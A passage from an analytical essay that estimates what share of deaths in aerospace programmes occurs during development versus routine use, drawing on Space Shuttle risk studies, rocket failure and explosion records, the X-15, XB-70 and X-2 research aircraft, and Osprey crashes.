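The numbers came from safety studies that NASA had to commission because the Shuttle was going to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe. IEEE Spectrum traces how the analysts reached them. The first study, by the J. H. Wiggins company, found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically in 1 in 59 to 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided to assume a lower failure rate for newer boosters, and chose 1 in 1,000 for each one, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative.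 A second study, by Teledyne for the Air Force in 1983, criticised these figures as arbitrary and inferred a failure rate of around 1 in 100 from the boosters' track record.

In its own 1985 analysis, NASA's Johnson Space Center classed a fracture of the booster case or its joints as "remote", a label it assigned a probability of 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that this rate would mean one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches. Five weeks after Challenger, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, still told Congress that the true risk was about 1 in 100,000, which he also described as the design objective. He said the estimate came from engineering judgement because NASA did not think it had a statistical database.

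John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager in 2011, said of the risk calculated in retrospect that there had been "no way to know at the time". He was partly right, since Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have predicted. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have put it at about 1 in 50.

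According to Benjamin and colleagues, Weatherwax, who co-wrote the 1983 study, had already estimated the overall risk at about 1 in 35, relying more heavily on launch data. That was still three or four times too low compared with the retrospective estimate, but far closer than management's figure. For the early Shuttle, the failure record of other rockets was a better guide than the judgement that its boosters were an exception. More detailed modelling did not immediately improve the estimates. NASA assessments, both limited in scope, gave 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998.

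### How small crews lower the development share

The calculation below estimates the expected deaths in each phase from the newspaper's retrospective rates, with two people on each test flight and six on each later one, which is close to the actual average. It uses the final risk of 1 in 90 for all of the last 110 flights. This understates the expected deaths, because the risk was higher for most of those years.

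| Flights | Expected losses | Crew per flight | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (testing) | 0.44 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 to 25 | 2.16 | 6 | 12.9 |
| 26 to 135 | 1.22 | 6 | 7.3 |
| Total | 3.82 | | 21.2 |

Testing accounts for 12% of the expected losses but 4% of the expected deaths. If the test flights had carried six people each, both shares would be 12%. A more realistic, higher risk estimate for the last 110 flights would lower both shares, because it would add expected losses and deaths only in service.

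An astronaut on a test flight faced about the same risk as one on the flights just before Challenger. Most of the expected deaths still fall in service, because NASA put three times as many people on each service flight as on a test flight, and flew many more times before it had reduced the risk. No one died on the test flights because of good luck, but testing's expected share of the deaths was already low.

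### Whether the Shuttle was ever operational

NASA declared the Shuttle operational after its fourth flight. As a result, crews grew, and STS-5 flew without usable ejection seats. NASA's reasoning was that "after the test flights, all unknowns would be resolved" and it would certify the vehicle for operational flights, according to the official Challenger report, as quoted by Big Think. As the survival probabilities show, four flights were too few to support that belief. The loss of the seats may have mattered less than it seems, because nobody had tested the Shuttle's escape system with crash dummies, as engineers had done for Apollo's, according to The Space Review's *STS-5 and the impact of Apollo-era decision-making*.

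Bryan O'Connor, the head of NASA's safety office, told Wall (2011), in *Will Human Spaceflight Ever Truly Be Safe?*, that the Shuttle was "still in a flight-test environment" and probably always would be, even with another 10 or 15 years of flying. He argued that manufacturers can fly a new aircraft a few thousand times before it enters service, but a space agency can't afford that, so it flies real missions while still testing the vehicle.

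O'Connor's classification is useful for deciding how to run the next flight. Under it, managers should keep collecting data and investigate every anomaly, and astronauts should understand that they are taking a test pilot's risk. But it doesn't help separate development deaths from deaths in routine use, because no crewed spacecraft has flown thousands of times, so every death on one would count as a development death.

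NASA's declaration that the Shuttle was operational is a weaker guide to danger, because the estimated risk was about 1 in 10 per flight when NASA made it. But it sets the boundary between development and routine use before anyone knows where the accidents will fall. It also marks when NASA began to rely on the Shuttle for its intended work and to put more people aboard.

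## Uncrewed rockets: early flights fail often, and a few explosions on the ground dominate the deaths

An uncrewed rocket can break up in flight without killing anyone, so lost vehicles and deaths need separate counts. Launches fail far more often when a design is new. Most of the people killed were on the ground before lift-off. On the lowest estimates, two explosions, one in 1960 during development and one in 1980 during routine use, account for 63% of the deaths. The share of deaths that occurred during development ranges from 13% to 86%, depending on which death tolls and accidents are included.

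### How often a first flight fails

*Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) found that 21 of 48 families of launchers (44%) failed outright on their first orbital attempt, while 25 succeeded and 2 partly succeeded. The counts come from the launch records of Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks spaceflight. After SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, fell into the Pacific in March 2006, many people remarked that most new rockets fail on their first flight, which was only a slight exaggeration. The 44% figure probably understates the danger for a completely untried rocket, because some of the successful families, such as Atlas and Titan 2, had already flown as missiles.

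Seradata, which keeps a launch database, followed 22 brand-new rockets introduced between 1990 and 2013 through their first five flights. The middle column below gives its results. Rockets drop out of that column as the flight number rises, sometimes because they failed. The American Conestoga, for example, failed on its only flight. The right-hand column therefore follows only the 12 rockets that had made all five flights.

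| Flight | Failures, all rockets | Failures, the 12 rockets with five flights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 22 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Second | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Third | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Fifth | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The decline is about as steep among the same 12 rockets, so it does not come only from bad designs disappearing. Some selection remains, because an owner is less likely to pay for a fifth flight of a rocket that keeps failing.

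Seradata also suggested that new rockets were getting more reliable, because 3 of the 10 introduced since 2000 failed on their first flight, compared with 8 of 12 in the 1990s. With so few rockets, a drop in the failure rate at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if reliability had not changed.

The Aerospace Corporation (2019), a non-profit that advises the US government on space, uses data from more than 800 American and European launches to predict the success of future military missions. It assumes that rockets become more reliable as they fly more, and it makes separate predictions for small, medium and heavy rockets because medium ones have been the most reliable. Of 11 small launchers, 4 failed on their first flight. Only one family had flown more than 20 times, so the predictions for later flights are uncertain.

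### Estimating the risk of a rocket that has not flown

Cross and Vesely, whose work for NASA showed that formal risk assessments understate early failures, wanted to estimate the chance of failure for a particular rocket before its first launch. From a database of launches between 1980 and 2017, they selected new vehicles whose developers had at least five earlier successes. They pooled the first and second flights because both had similarly high failure rates. Of 151 launches, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. The 5th and 95th percentile bounds on that average were 1 in 16 and 1 in 7.

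They then assigned each failure to a part of the rocket. Upper-stage engines, stage separation and the release of the fairing (the shell around the satellite) caused three failures each. Dividing a part's failures by the number of such parts flown gives a probability of failure per part. First-stage liquid engines, for example, failed twice in 203 uses, or about 1% of the time. If a rocket has n copies of a part and each fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is

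1 − (1 − p)^n

For three first-stage engines this gives 2.9%. Cross and Vesely repeated the calculation for every part of an imaginary two-stage rocket with three first-stage engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines. The chance of a failure on the first flight came to 13.4%, or about 1 in 7.5. This is worse than the average of 1 in 10 because the rocket has more parts than most.

The last step adjusts the estimate for experience, which lowers it to 7.0% after one successful flight, 2.4% after five and 1.3% (1 in 75) after ten. These figures assume a rocket that has never failed, and the average rocket on its eleventh flight would be more dangerous.

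A designer who reuses proven parts can count some of this experience before the first launch. Giving the solid boosters, the upper-stage engines and part of the steering system credit for five flights lowers the estimated first-flight risk from 13.4% to about 9%. The amount of credit is a judgement, and Cross and Vesely warn that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has. The probabilities for individual parts are also rough, and the steering system's is based on a single failure in 512 uses.

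*Satellite statistics*, McDowell's running count on Jonathan's Space Pages, gives a baseline for all these figures. As of 2025, it listed a total of 7,012 orbital attempts and 395 failures.

| Source | Launches counted | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seradata | First flights of brand-new rockets, 1990 to 2013 | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| Day | First orbital attempts by launcher families, to March 2006 | 21 of 48 | 44% |
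| The Aerospace Corporation | First flights of small American and European launchers | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Cross and Vesely | First two flights of new or modified rockets from experienced developers | 15 of 151 | 10% |
| Jonathan's Space Pages | All orbital attempts, into 2025 | 395 of 7,012 | 5.6% |

NASA's 10% is much lower than the other first-flight figures. Pooling the first two flights explains little of the gap, since 17 of the 42 first and second flights in Seradata's table failed, or 40%. The main difference is that Cross and Vesely count any rocket with a significant change, such as a different upper stage, as new, so their chart contains 20 versions of Atlas alone. They also exclude beginners, who account for some of the worst records in Seradata's table. A reasonable starting estimate of the failure rate is therefore near 50% for a new company's first rocket and near 10% for an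 established company's modified one.

Despite these high failure rates, first flights account for only a small share of all failures, because a rocket family has one first flight and may then make hundreds more. The 21 failed first attempts in Day's list are equal to about 5% of the 395 failures in McDowell's later total. New families have appeared since 2006, but doubling the 21 to allow for them would raise the share to only 11%.

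### Falcon 9 and Starship

By 29 November 2026, SpaceX's Falcon 9 family, including the larger Falcon Heavy, had made 720 launches. Of these, 717 were full successes, one was a partial failure, and two were complete failures, in 2015 and 2024. Another Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad in September 2016 during fuelling for an engine test. The current version of the Falcon 9 has failed once in 650 flights.

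Falcon 9's three major losses all came after it had started carrying cargo and satellites for customers, so none of them count as development losses. SpaceX had made many of its early mistakes on Falcon 1, which failed three times before reaching orbit. If the two rockets are counted as one programme, and those three flights as development, then three of the six losses happened in development.

Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX hopes will reach Mars, had flown 15 times by mid-November 2026 and failed on 5 of those flights. All the failures came at the start of the first two versions. Version 1 failed on its first two flights and then succeeded four times. Version 2, which introduced a redesigned upper stage in early 2025, failed on its first three flights and then succeeded twice. Version 3 has succeeded on all four of its flights. A single curve through all 15 flights would miss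 the setback with Version 2.

The standard for a successful test flight is lenient. Starship's third flight counts as a success although both stages were lost on the way down. On the twelfth, according to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026), engines failed on both stages, and the upper stage burst into flames after reaching its target in the Indian Ocean, as SpaceX had expected. The flight record also omits losses on the ground, such as an upper stage that blew up during a test in June 2025 (Cardenas and Donaldson, *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight*, 2025).

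It is not yet clear whether Starship has left development. On 28 September 2026 it reached orbit for the first time and released 26 working Starlink internet satellites, which is part of its intended job. The next flight, on 13 November, was meant to deliver 26 more, but Exame's *SpaceX lança Starship em missão com previsão de 14 voltas* (2026) still called it a test. Vesti.bg's *Неуспешен опит за улавяне на Starship* (2026) reported that its booster came down in the sea and caught fire instead of returning to the launch tower. Either way, all five failed flights came during development, a share of 100%. Starship has made few service flights, if any, and as it makes more, that share can only stay the same or fall.

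### Who died, and in which phase

The table below counts deaths since 1960 from fires, explosions, gas leaks and falling debris linked to a particular uncrewed rocket. It omits falls and construction accidents, as well as amateur and research rockets that cannot reach orbit. It also omits deaths already counted under crewed spaceflight, such as those in the SpaceShipTwo ground explosion.

| Accident | Phase | Deaths |
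|---|---|---|
| R-16 missile, Baikonur, 1960 | Development | 54 to 300 |
| R-9 missile, Baikonur, 1963 | Development | 7 |
| Long March 3B, Xichang, 1996 | Development | 6 to 100 |
| VLS-1, Alcântara, 2003 | Development | 21 |
| Four smaller accidents, 1968 to 1995 | Development | 5 |
| Delta, Cape Canaveral, 1964 | Routine use | 3 |
| Kosmos-3M, Plesetsk, 1973 | Routine use | 9 |
| Vostok-2M, Plesetsk, 1980 | Routine use | 48 |
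| Long March 2E, Xichang, 1995 | Routine use | At least 6 |
| Soyuz-U, Plesetsk, 2002 | Routine use | 1 |
| Soyuz carrying a cargo ship, Baikonur, 2017 | Routine use | 2 |

Crews were preparing a prototype of the R-16, a Soviet intercontinental missile, for its first test flight when the second-stage engine ignited on the pad and ruptured the fueled first stage beneath it. Soldiers and engineers were gathered around the missile, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin was among the dead. The Soviet authorities suppressed the news, which is one reason estimates of the death toll differ so widely. A state commission in 1994 put the toll at 78.

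The VLS-1 was Brazil's attempt at a satellite launcher. Its first two flights had failed, and the third rocket exploded at the Alcântara launch centre during launch preparations, killing 21 people. The four smaller development accidents happened during ground tests or preparations for tests. In 1968 an oxygen tank exploded as a Soviet crew prepared an uncrewed lunar spacecraft for launch, killing one man. A Titan IV booster fell from a crane at a test stand in 1990, a pipe for Japan's H-II burst in a pressure test in 1991, and nitrogen suffocated two technicians during tests of Europe's Ariane 5 in 1995. Neither the H-II nor the Ariane 5 had flown. The Titan IV had, but its booster was there for a test, so the death counts as a development death.

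The service accidents involved rockets with established records. The Vostok-2M had failed in flight once in 16 years, and the one that exploded in 1980 would have been the 70th to launch. Crews were fuelling it when hydrogen peroxide reacted with lead solder in a filter. The fire killed 44 people, and four more died in hospital. The Kosmos-3M had been in regular use since the late 1960s.

Two classifications are open to argument. The R-9 burned in its silo when oxygen leaked and a spark started a fire. It had not yet entered military service, so it belongs in development, but counting it as an operational missile would lower development's share of deaths by about four percentage points. The Long March 3B is harder to classify because it was on its maiden flight, which normally counts as a test, but China was already using it for its intended purpose, to launch a customer's communications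 satellite, Intelsat 708.

### How far one accident moves the share

| What is counted | Development deaths | All deaths | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents, lowest tolls | 93 | 162 | 57% |
| All accidents, with 78 deaths for the R-16 and the lowest tolls elsewhere | 117 | 186 | 63% |
| All accidents, highest tolls | 433 | 502 | 86% |
| Without the R-16, lowest tolls | 39 | 108 | 36% |
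| Without either missile, lowest tolls | 32 | 101 | 32% |
| Without the 1980 Plesetsk explosion, lowest tolls | 93 | 114 | 82% |
| All accidents, with the Long March 3B in routine use, lowest tolls | 87 | 162 | 54% |

Removing the R-16 lowers development's share of deaths from 57% to 36%, while removing the 1980 explosion instead raises it to 82%. There is a reasonable case for leaving out the R-16, since it was a weapon and the list contains almost no other missile accidents. A count that includes missiles should also include accidents in operational missile silos, which could add deaths in routine use. If we leave out both missiles, count the Long March 3B deaths as routine use and accept the estimate of 100, development's share falls to 13% (26 of 195).

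The rule about particular rockets matters less. In 2004 a fire in India killed six people who were working on an experimental block of solid propellant, and adding them would raise the first figure from 57% to 59%.

This sensitivity limits what the death share can tell a forecaster. The 162 deaths are not 162 independent observations, because everyone killed in one explosion died in the same phase. A common correction divides the square of the total by the sum of the squares of the individual tolls:

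effective number of accidents = (Σd)² / Σd²

Here d is the number of deaths in each accident. If every accident killed the same number of people, the formula would give the actual number of accidents. The table covers 14 accidents, but the formula gives 4.5 on the lowest tolls and 2.4 on the highest. With the 4.5 figure, the standard error of the 57% share is about 23 percentage points, compared with 4 if each death were independent. One future service accident that killed 50 people would lower the share to 44%, even if nothing else about rockets had changed.

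The share of fatal accidents that happened in development changes less when the R-16 is excluded, from 8 of 14 (57%) to 7 of 13 (54%). This share is a better starting estimate of whether the next fatal accident might occur in development, although with only 14 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 82%. To estimate how many people would die, a forecaster would need to know how many will be close to the rocket.

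### Why fuelling and siting matter more than flight failures

At least 138 of the 162 deaths (85%) happened before lift-off. Another nine people died in the 1973 Plesetsk explosion during a launch, and 15 deaths (9%) clearly came from rockets that had left the ground. If we use the highest death tolls, that last share rises to 22%, because of the Long March 3B.

Rockets fail in flight far more often than they explode near ground crews. Only three of the fatal accidents in the table were clearly failures after lift-off, while McDowell counts 395 failed orbital attempts. Even including the 1973 explosion, only about 1 failed launch in 100 killed anyone on the ground. The table may omit some deaths in secretive programmes, but it would take many to change the pattern.

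The pattern makes sense because people work beside a rocket before launch and leave before it flies. The danger to a ground crew depends on how often they work near a fuelled rocket, how likely it is to ignite while they are there, and how many of them are within reach of the blast. The flight record doesn't measure any of these. The Vostok-2M had failed in flight only once when a fire during fuelling killed dozens of people nearby. The Falcon 9 that exploded in 2016 was also in regular service and being fuelled, but nobody was close enough to be hurt.

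For people who live nearby, the location of the launch site matters most. *Historic and Current Launcher Success Rates*, a NASA presentation by Rust, found that more than half of launcher failures happened within three minutes of launch and 70% within five. A rocket that fails in the first seconds is still close to its launch site and carries most of its fuel. If it fails over the sea, it may do little harm. The wreckage of two Starships that exploded in early 2025 fell towards the Atlantic, and none of Starship's five failed flights killed anyone. The accident records include one death at Starship's Texas base, in May 2026, when a beam collapsed and pulled down a contractor harnessed to it.

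Xichang is an inland launch site with villages close by, and two rockets launched there killed residents. In January 1995, a Long March 2E, a type in service since 1990, veered off course and exploded in the air, and its debris killed at least six people. In February 1996, the first Long March 3B veered off course immediately after launch and hit a village 22 seconds into its flight, destroying 80 houses. China reported six deaths and 57 injuries, while an American source estimated 100 deaths.

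Even successful launches can kill people. In 2017 a Soyuz sent a cargo ship towards the International Space Station as planned, but falling debris started a grass fire that killed two men whose job was to recover the pieces.

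## The X-15 and the XB-70: aircraft that never entered service

*Ad Inexplorata* (1996), the Air Force Flight Test Center's history of the Californian base where the X-15 and the XB-70 flew, distinguishes research aircraft, which answered largely theoretical questions, from prototypes of aircraft meant for service. The X-15 was a research aircraft from the start, a rocket plane that NASA and the US military built to study flight at more than five times the speed of sound. The XB-70 Valkyrie began as a design for a bomber that would cruise at three times the speed of sound, but the government cancelled production and used the two prototypes as research aircraft.

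Neither the X-15 nor the XB-70 entered service, so 100% of the deaths they caused came in development. That share would be the same if the aircraft had been ten times safer. Deaths per flight is a better measure of the danger, although both programmes had too few deaths to estimate that rate well.

### Five serious accidents in the X-15 programme

Three X-15s made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. On each flight, a B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The pilot then fired the rocket engine and glided back to land on a dry lake bed. According to NASA, a typical flight lasted 8 to 12 minutes.

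| Date | Accident | Pilot | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1959 | An engine chamber exploded, and the fuselage broke in the emergency landing | Unhurt | Flew again three months later |
| June 1960 | A fuel tank burst during an engine test on the ground, causing an explosion | Unhurt | Lost everything behind the wing, but flew after a rebuild |
| November 1962 | The engine stuck at 35% thrust, and the aircraft rolled over after an emergency landing | Seriously injured | Returned as a longer version with extra fuel tanks |
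| October 1967 | Heat burned through a protective coating at 6.7 times the speed of sound | Unhurt | Never flew again |
| November 1967 | The aircraft spun, dived and broke up | Died | Destroyed |

Jenkins (2000), in *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle*, describes all five. The 1960 explosion threw the cockpit 30 feet forward with Scott Crossfield inside. John McKay, the pilot in 1962, suffered crushed vertebrae, according to the military media service DVIDS, but returned to make 22 more X-15 flights. In October 1967, a few more seconds of heating would have destroyed the aircraft, according to NASA. An earlier flight had caused similar but milder damage, which engineers did not treat as a warning.

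### How Michael Adams died

On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams, an Air Force pilot, took off on his seventh X-15 flight with several experiments aboard. One used a motor-driven probe in a pod on the right wingtip. Nobody had tested the probe in thin air, because managers required such tests only for equipment they considered critical to flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

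One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The disturbance affected the flight computer and the MH-96, an adaptive control system. The MH-96 adjusted how strongly the control surfaces responded, and it fired small thrusters where the air was too thin for those surfaces to work.

Adams reported warning lights, then switched his main attitude indicator to a mode that pilots used only occasionally. As he rocked the wings for an experiment, the aircraft rolled further than planned and its nose began drifting right. After passing the top of his climb, he switched to controlling the thrusters directly. He seems to have read the indicator as if it were in its normal mode, and he did not correct the drift. The control room had no display of his heading, and a controller told him he was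 in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

The X-15 came out of the spin after three turns and entered a steep dive, upside down. Jenkins thinks Adams was still high enough to have a good chance of recovering. But the MH-96, which Adams had apparently forgotten to switch off, began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits. The aircraft pitched violently as the air thickened, and it broke up 4 minutes and 47 seconds after release. NASA's *Michael J. Adams* gives 10 minutes and 35 seconds, but that is hard to reconcile with its clock times of 10:30 for the release and 10:34 for the spin.

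Investigators have disagreed about the pilot's part in the accident. The original board blamed distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They put more weight on the untested probe and on ground controllers, who had clear signs of a malfunction but let the mission continue. Engineers already knew the MH-96 could oscillate in this way. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace vehicle with an adaptive control system had lost its crew in a flight accident.

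### What one death in 199 flights can show

The X-15's one death in 199 flights is a rate of 0.5% per flight. With only one death, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.013% to 2.8%, or from about 1 in 7,900 to 1 in 36, a difference of more than 200-fold. If the true risk were at the bottom of that range, the programme would have had only a 2.5% chance of any fatal flight. If it were at the top, the programme would have had only a 2.5% chance of one or none.

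Near-fatal accidents help narrow this range. Four of the five accidents in the table happened in flight, a rate of 2% per flight, with an interval from about 0.5% to 5%. This is the chance of a serious accident, not of a death, but the top of the interval is only about nine times the bottom.

Jenkins calls the X-15 "remarkably safe" compared with other aircraft of its time, but that standard was low. At least 13 people died at the base in 1948 alone, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center. The X-15's record also looks better per flight than per hour, because its flights were short. At about ten minutes each, its 199 flights total only 33 hours in the air, so its one death works out to about 3 per 100 hours.

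### The XB-70 collision

The two XB-70s made 129 flights between 1964 and 1969, 83 by the first aircraft and 46 by the second. The only fatal flight was the second aircraft's last, on 8 June 1966. According to the X-Hunters' *Midair! Midair!*, Al White and his co-pilot, Carl Cross, were to make 12 airspeed calibration runs and a supersonic test that day, then join four smaller jets for publicity photographs. General Electric had made the engines of all five aircraft, and Time reported that the company got Air Force officers to approve the session.

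Joe Walker, who had flown the X-15 higher than anyone else, was flying an F-104 fighter close to the XB-70. About a minute after the film cameras stopped, swirling air from the XB-70's wing pulled the F-104 into a collision, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *XB-70 June 8, 1966*. Walker died. The XB-70 flew on for 16 seconds before it began to roll over, according to This Day in Aviation. White ejected with severe injuries, but Cross died. According to the Super Sabre Society, Air Force investigators found that Walker could have seen the XB-70's wing only by looking back uncomfortably over his shoulder. He had probably judged his position from the fuselage instead.

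The two deaths count as development deaths because the XB-70 was still experimental, and the definition of development depends on the aircraft's status, not the purpose of each flight. By the same rule, a crash on an airliner's publicity flight counts as routine use if the airliner has already entered service. The collision could reasonably be treated as an accident of ordinary flying, since the photographs tested nothing and a fighter could have hit a bomber in regular service in the same way. But leaving such deaths out of development while including them in routine use would bias development's share of deaths downward.

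Walker was flying an F-104, a version of a fighter already in service, but his death belongs in the XB-70's count because he died as a result of flying beside one. Similarly, villagers hit by a falling rocket belong in the count of deaths for that rocket. The count of spaceflight deaths excludes astronauts who died in training jets, but their case is different because no spacecraft played a part in those crashes.

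Counting both men, the XB-70s had 1.6 deaths per 100 flights, about three times the X-15's rate. But they flew for about 250 hours in total, which gives 0.8 deaths per 100 hours, roughly a quarter of the X-15's rate.

The collision happened during a photo session, so it is little evidence of how dangerous the XB-70's test flights were. Nobody died on the other 128 flights, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of a fatal accident of up to 2.3% per flight.

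### Other research aircraft of the same era

In 1947, an aircraft in the Bell X-1 series became the first to break the sound barrier in level flight. The Bell X-2 was a later rocket plane intended to fly at two to three times the speed of sound. The table excludes flights in which the aircraft stayed attached to its carrier. Records of the X-1 series differ by a flight or two.

| Programme | Aircraft built | Aircraft destroyed | Flights | Deaths | Deaths per 100 flights | Development share |
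|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-1 series | 6 | 3 | About 238 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0 of 0) |
| X-2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 15 | 100% |
| X-15 | 3 | 1 | 199 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| XB-70 | 2 | 1 | 129 | 2 | 1.6 | 100% |

In May 1953 an X-2 exploded while attached to its carrier aircraft, killing the X-2's pilot, Jean Ziegler, and a member of the carrier's crew, Frank Wolko. The other X-2 crashed in September 1956, minutes after its pilot, Milburn Apt, became the first person to fly faster than three times the speed of sound. Apt separated the escape capsule but did not get out before it hit the ground.

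The difference in deaths between the X-1 and the X-2 was partly luck. Three X-1s also exploded, either on the ground or while attached to their carrier aircraft, and never flew again. Investigators blamed leather gaskets that could explode in contact with liquid oxygen, and they suspected the same fault in the X-2. Nobody died in the X-1 explosions, but the one in the X-2 killed two people. Although the X-1 programme had no deaths, Howard Lilly, who flew the X-1 six times, died in 1948 in another research aircraft, the D-558-1, when its engine failed and cut the control cables, according to NASA.

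Only one of the X-2's two fatal accidents happened in free flight. That is a rate of 5% over 20 flights, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25% and overlaps with the X-15's. Counting both accidents makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference between the programmes. If the risk per flight had been the same in both, there would have been only about a 2% chance that at least two of their three fatal accidents involved the X-2.

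### Why the share cannot measure their safety

In the two-phase formula, an aircraft that never enters service has no service exposure, so its development share of deaths is 100% whenever its hazard rate is above zero. The X-2 had 30 times as many deaths per flight as the X-15, but both have a development share of 100%. The Space Shuttle lost its crew on 1.5% of its flights, three times the X-15's rate, but its development share of crew deaths is 0%.

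Chance can also determine whether a programme's share is defined. If the X-15's true risk was 1 in 199 per flight, the programme could easily have ended without a death, and its share would have been undefined, like that of the X-1 series.

The X-15's 100% also depends on treating all of its flights as development. NASA's booklet *Research at the Edge of Space* reports that by autumn 1963, after almost 100 flights, the aircraft had essentially completed its original research and begun carrying other experiments. According to Jenkins, those experiments supplied more than 65% of the programme's data by the end of 1964. If carrying them counts as routine use, Adams died in service and the share falls from 100% to 0%, the only two values possible with one death. Development is the better classification, because it includes experimental operation and nobody had declared the X-15 ready for regular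 service.

Research aircraft can therefore distort a larger reference class. Adding the six deaths in the table to a count for aircraft that entered service would raise the share of deaths that occur in development, even though testing the aircraft that entered service was no more dangerous than before. Removing every cancelled aircraft can make that share too low, because some programmes end after a fatal test. A forecaster needs to estimate how likely a new technology is to enter service before estimating how its deaths might divide between development and routine use if it does.

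### Whether later vehicles should share the X-15's death

The X-15's results helped engineers design Apollo and the Space Shuttle. Jenkins reports that its flights showed the heating theories of the late 1950s overestimated the heat by 30 to 40%. Engineers adopted a better model and used it for the Apollo spacecraft. The coating that failed in October 1967 had taken six weeks to apply, and the experience helped persuade NASA not to use a spray-on coating on the Shuttle. X-15 pilots also showed that a fast, heavy aircraft could land precisely without power, as the Shuttle later did. The full influence is hard to trace, because many engineers felt they owed much to the X-15 but struggled to give concrete examples.

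If Adams's death is counted as part of learning how to build the Shuttle, the development share of Shuttle crew deaths rises from 0 of 14 to 1 of 15, or 7%. Counting it towards Apollo would leave that programme's share at 100%, because all three of its crew deaths came in development and Adams's would be a fourth. Assigning his death to both programmes would count it twice in any combined total, and the list of crewed spaceflight deaths already includes it once.

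The X-15's designers also used high-speed data from earlier research planes to solve the instability that had troubled the X-1 and X-2. By the same reasoning, the Shuttle's count should include the X-2's three deaths, which would raise its development share to 4 of 18, or 22%. The count would also have to include the flights on which nobody died, or the hazard rate in development would be too high. This chain has no natural end, so a count for a single vehicle should leave out its predecessors' deaths, while a count for high-speed flight as a whole can include each programme once.

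## Aircraft that entered service: the Osprey, the 737 MAX and home-built aeroplanes

An aircraft that enters service can kill people during development or in routine use, so the share of its deaths that occur in development can be anything from 0% to 100%. That share is 48% for the V-22 Osprey, a US military transport, and 0% for the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that has killed more than five times as many people. Home-built aeroplanes differ from both because thousands of people build their own copies, and each copy goes through its own test phase.

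### The Osprey: almost half the deaths in development

The Osprey takes off with its rotors pointing upwards, like a helicopter, then tilts them forward to cruise like an aeroplane. It first flew in 1989. The Marine Corps declared its version ready for limited use in 2007, followed by the Air Force in 2009 and the Navy in 2021. The table lists the fatal accidents up to December 2025.

| Date | Place | What happened | Deaths | Phase |
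|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | Virginia | Engine fire and failure on a pre-production aircraft | 7 | Development |
| April 2000 | Marana, Arizona | A rotor lost lift during a simulated rescue | 19 | Development |
| December 2000 | North Carolina | Hydraulic leak and software error | 4 | Development |
| April 2010 | Afghanistan | Crash during a night landing | 4 | Routine use |
| July 2011 | Afghanistan | A crew chief fell from the aircraft | 1 | Routine use |
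| April 2012 | Morocco | Crash during an exercise | 2 | Routine use |
| October 2014 | Arabian Sea | Loss of power after take-off; a Marine bailed out and drowned | 1 | Routine use |
| May 2015 | Hawaii | Hard landing after an engine took in dust | 2 | Routine use |
| August 2017 | Off Australia | Collision with a ship, then a crash into the sea | 3 | Routine use |
| March 2022 | Norway | Steep turns at low altitude | 4 | Routine use |
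| June 2022 | California | Clutch malfunction and gearbox failure | 5 | Routine use |
| August 2023 | Australia | Crash during an exercise | 3 | Routine use |
| November 2023 | Off Japan | Gearbox failure | 8 | Routine use |

Development accounts for 30 of the Osprey's 63 deaths (48%) but 3 of its 13 fatal accidents (23%). Some accounts list four development crashes because they include one in June 1991 that injured two people and killed nobody. The Cipher Brief also puts development deaths at about 30, but counts at least 35 deaths since 2007, which would lower the development share to 46%.

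Small test crews lowered development's share of deaths on the Space Shuttle, but a test flight with passengers raised it on the Osprey. The aircraft that crashed at Marana was carrying 15 passengers to simulate a rescue. With only its four crew aboard, development's share would have been 15 of 48 deaths, or 31%, rather than the actual 48%. The correction for unequal death tolls, used earlier for rockets, reduces the 13 accidents to an effective number of about 7, so the standard error of the 48% is about 19 percentage points.

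Development's share of the deaths depends even more on when development is taken to have ended. The Marine Corps received its first production Osprey in 1999, and Marines were flying the aircraft in both crashes of 2000. If development ended with that delivery, its share would fall to 7 of 63 deaths, or 11%. The 2007 declaration is the better boundary, because the Marine Corps grounded the fleet after the second crash and engineers modified the aircraft before it went on operations.

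Development was much more dangerous than service per hour flown. Marine squadrons have flown more than 600,000 hours since 2007, according to the Marine Corps aviation plan quoted in *Marine Corps says Ospreys are getting a safety-focused overhaul* (Nieberg, 2026). The table's 50,000 hours for development is an assumed ceiling, and probably a generous one, since the Marine Corps had only eight Ospreys when it grounded them in December 2000.

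| Phase | Flight hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Deaths per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 50,000 at most (assumed) | At least 6 (3 accidents) | At least 60 (30 deaths) |
| Routine use, Marine Corps only | More than 600,000 | At most 1.3 (8 accidents) | At most 3.5 (21 deaths) |

The Osprey's fatal accident rate per flight hour was therefore at least four times as high in development as in Marine service. The two phases have similar death totals because it has flown many more hours in service.

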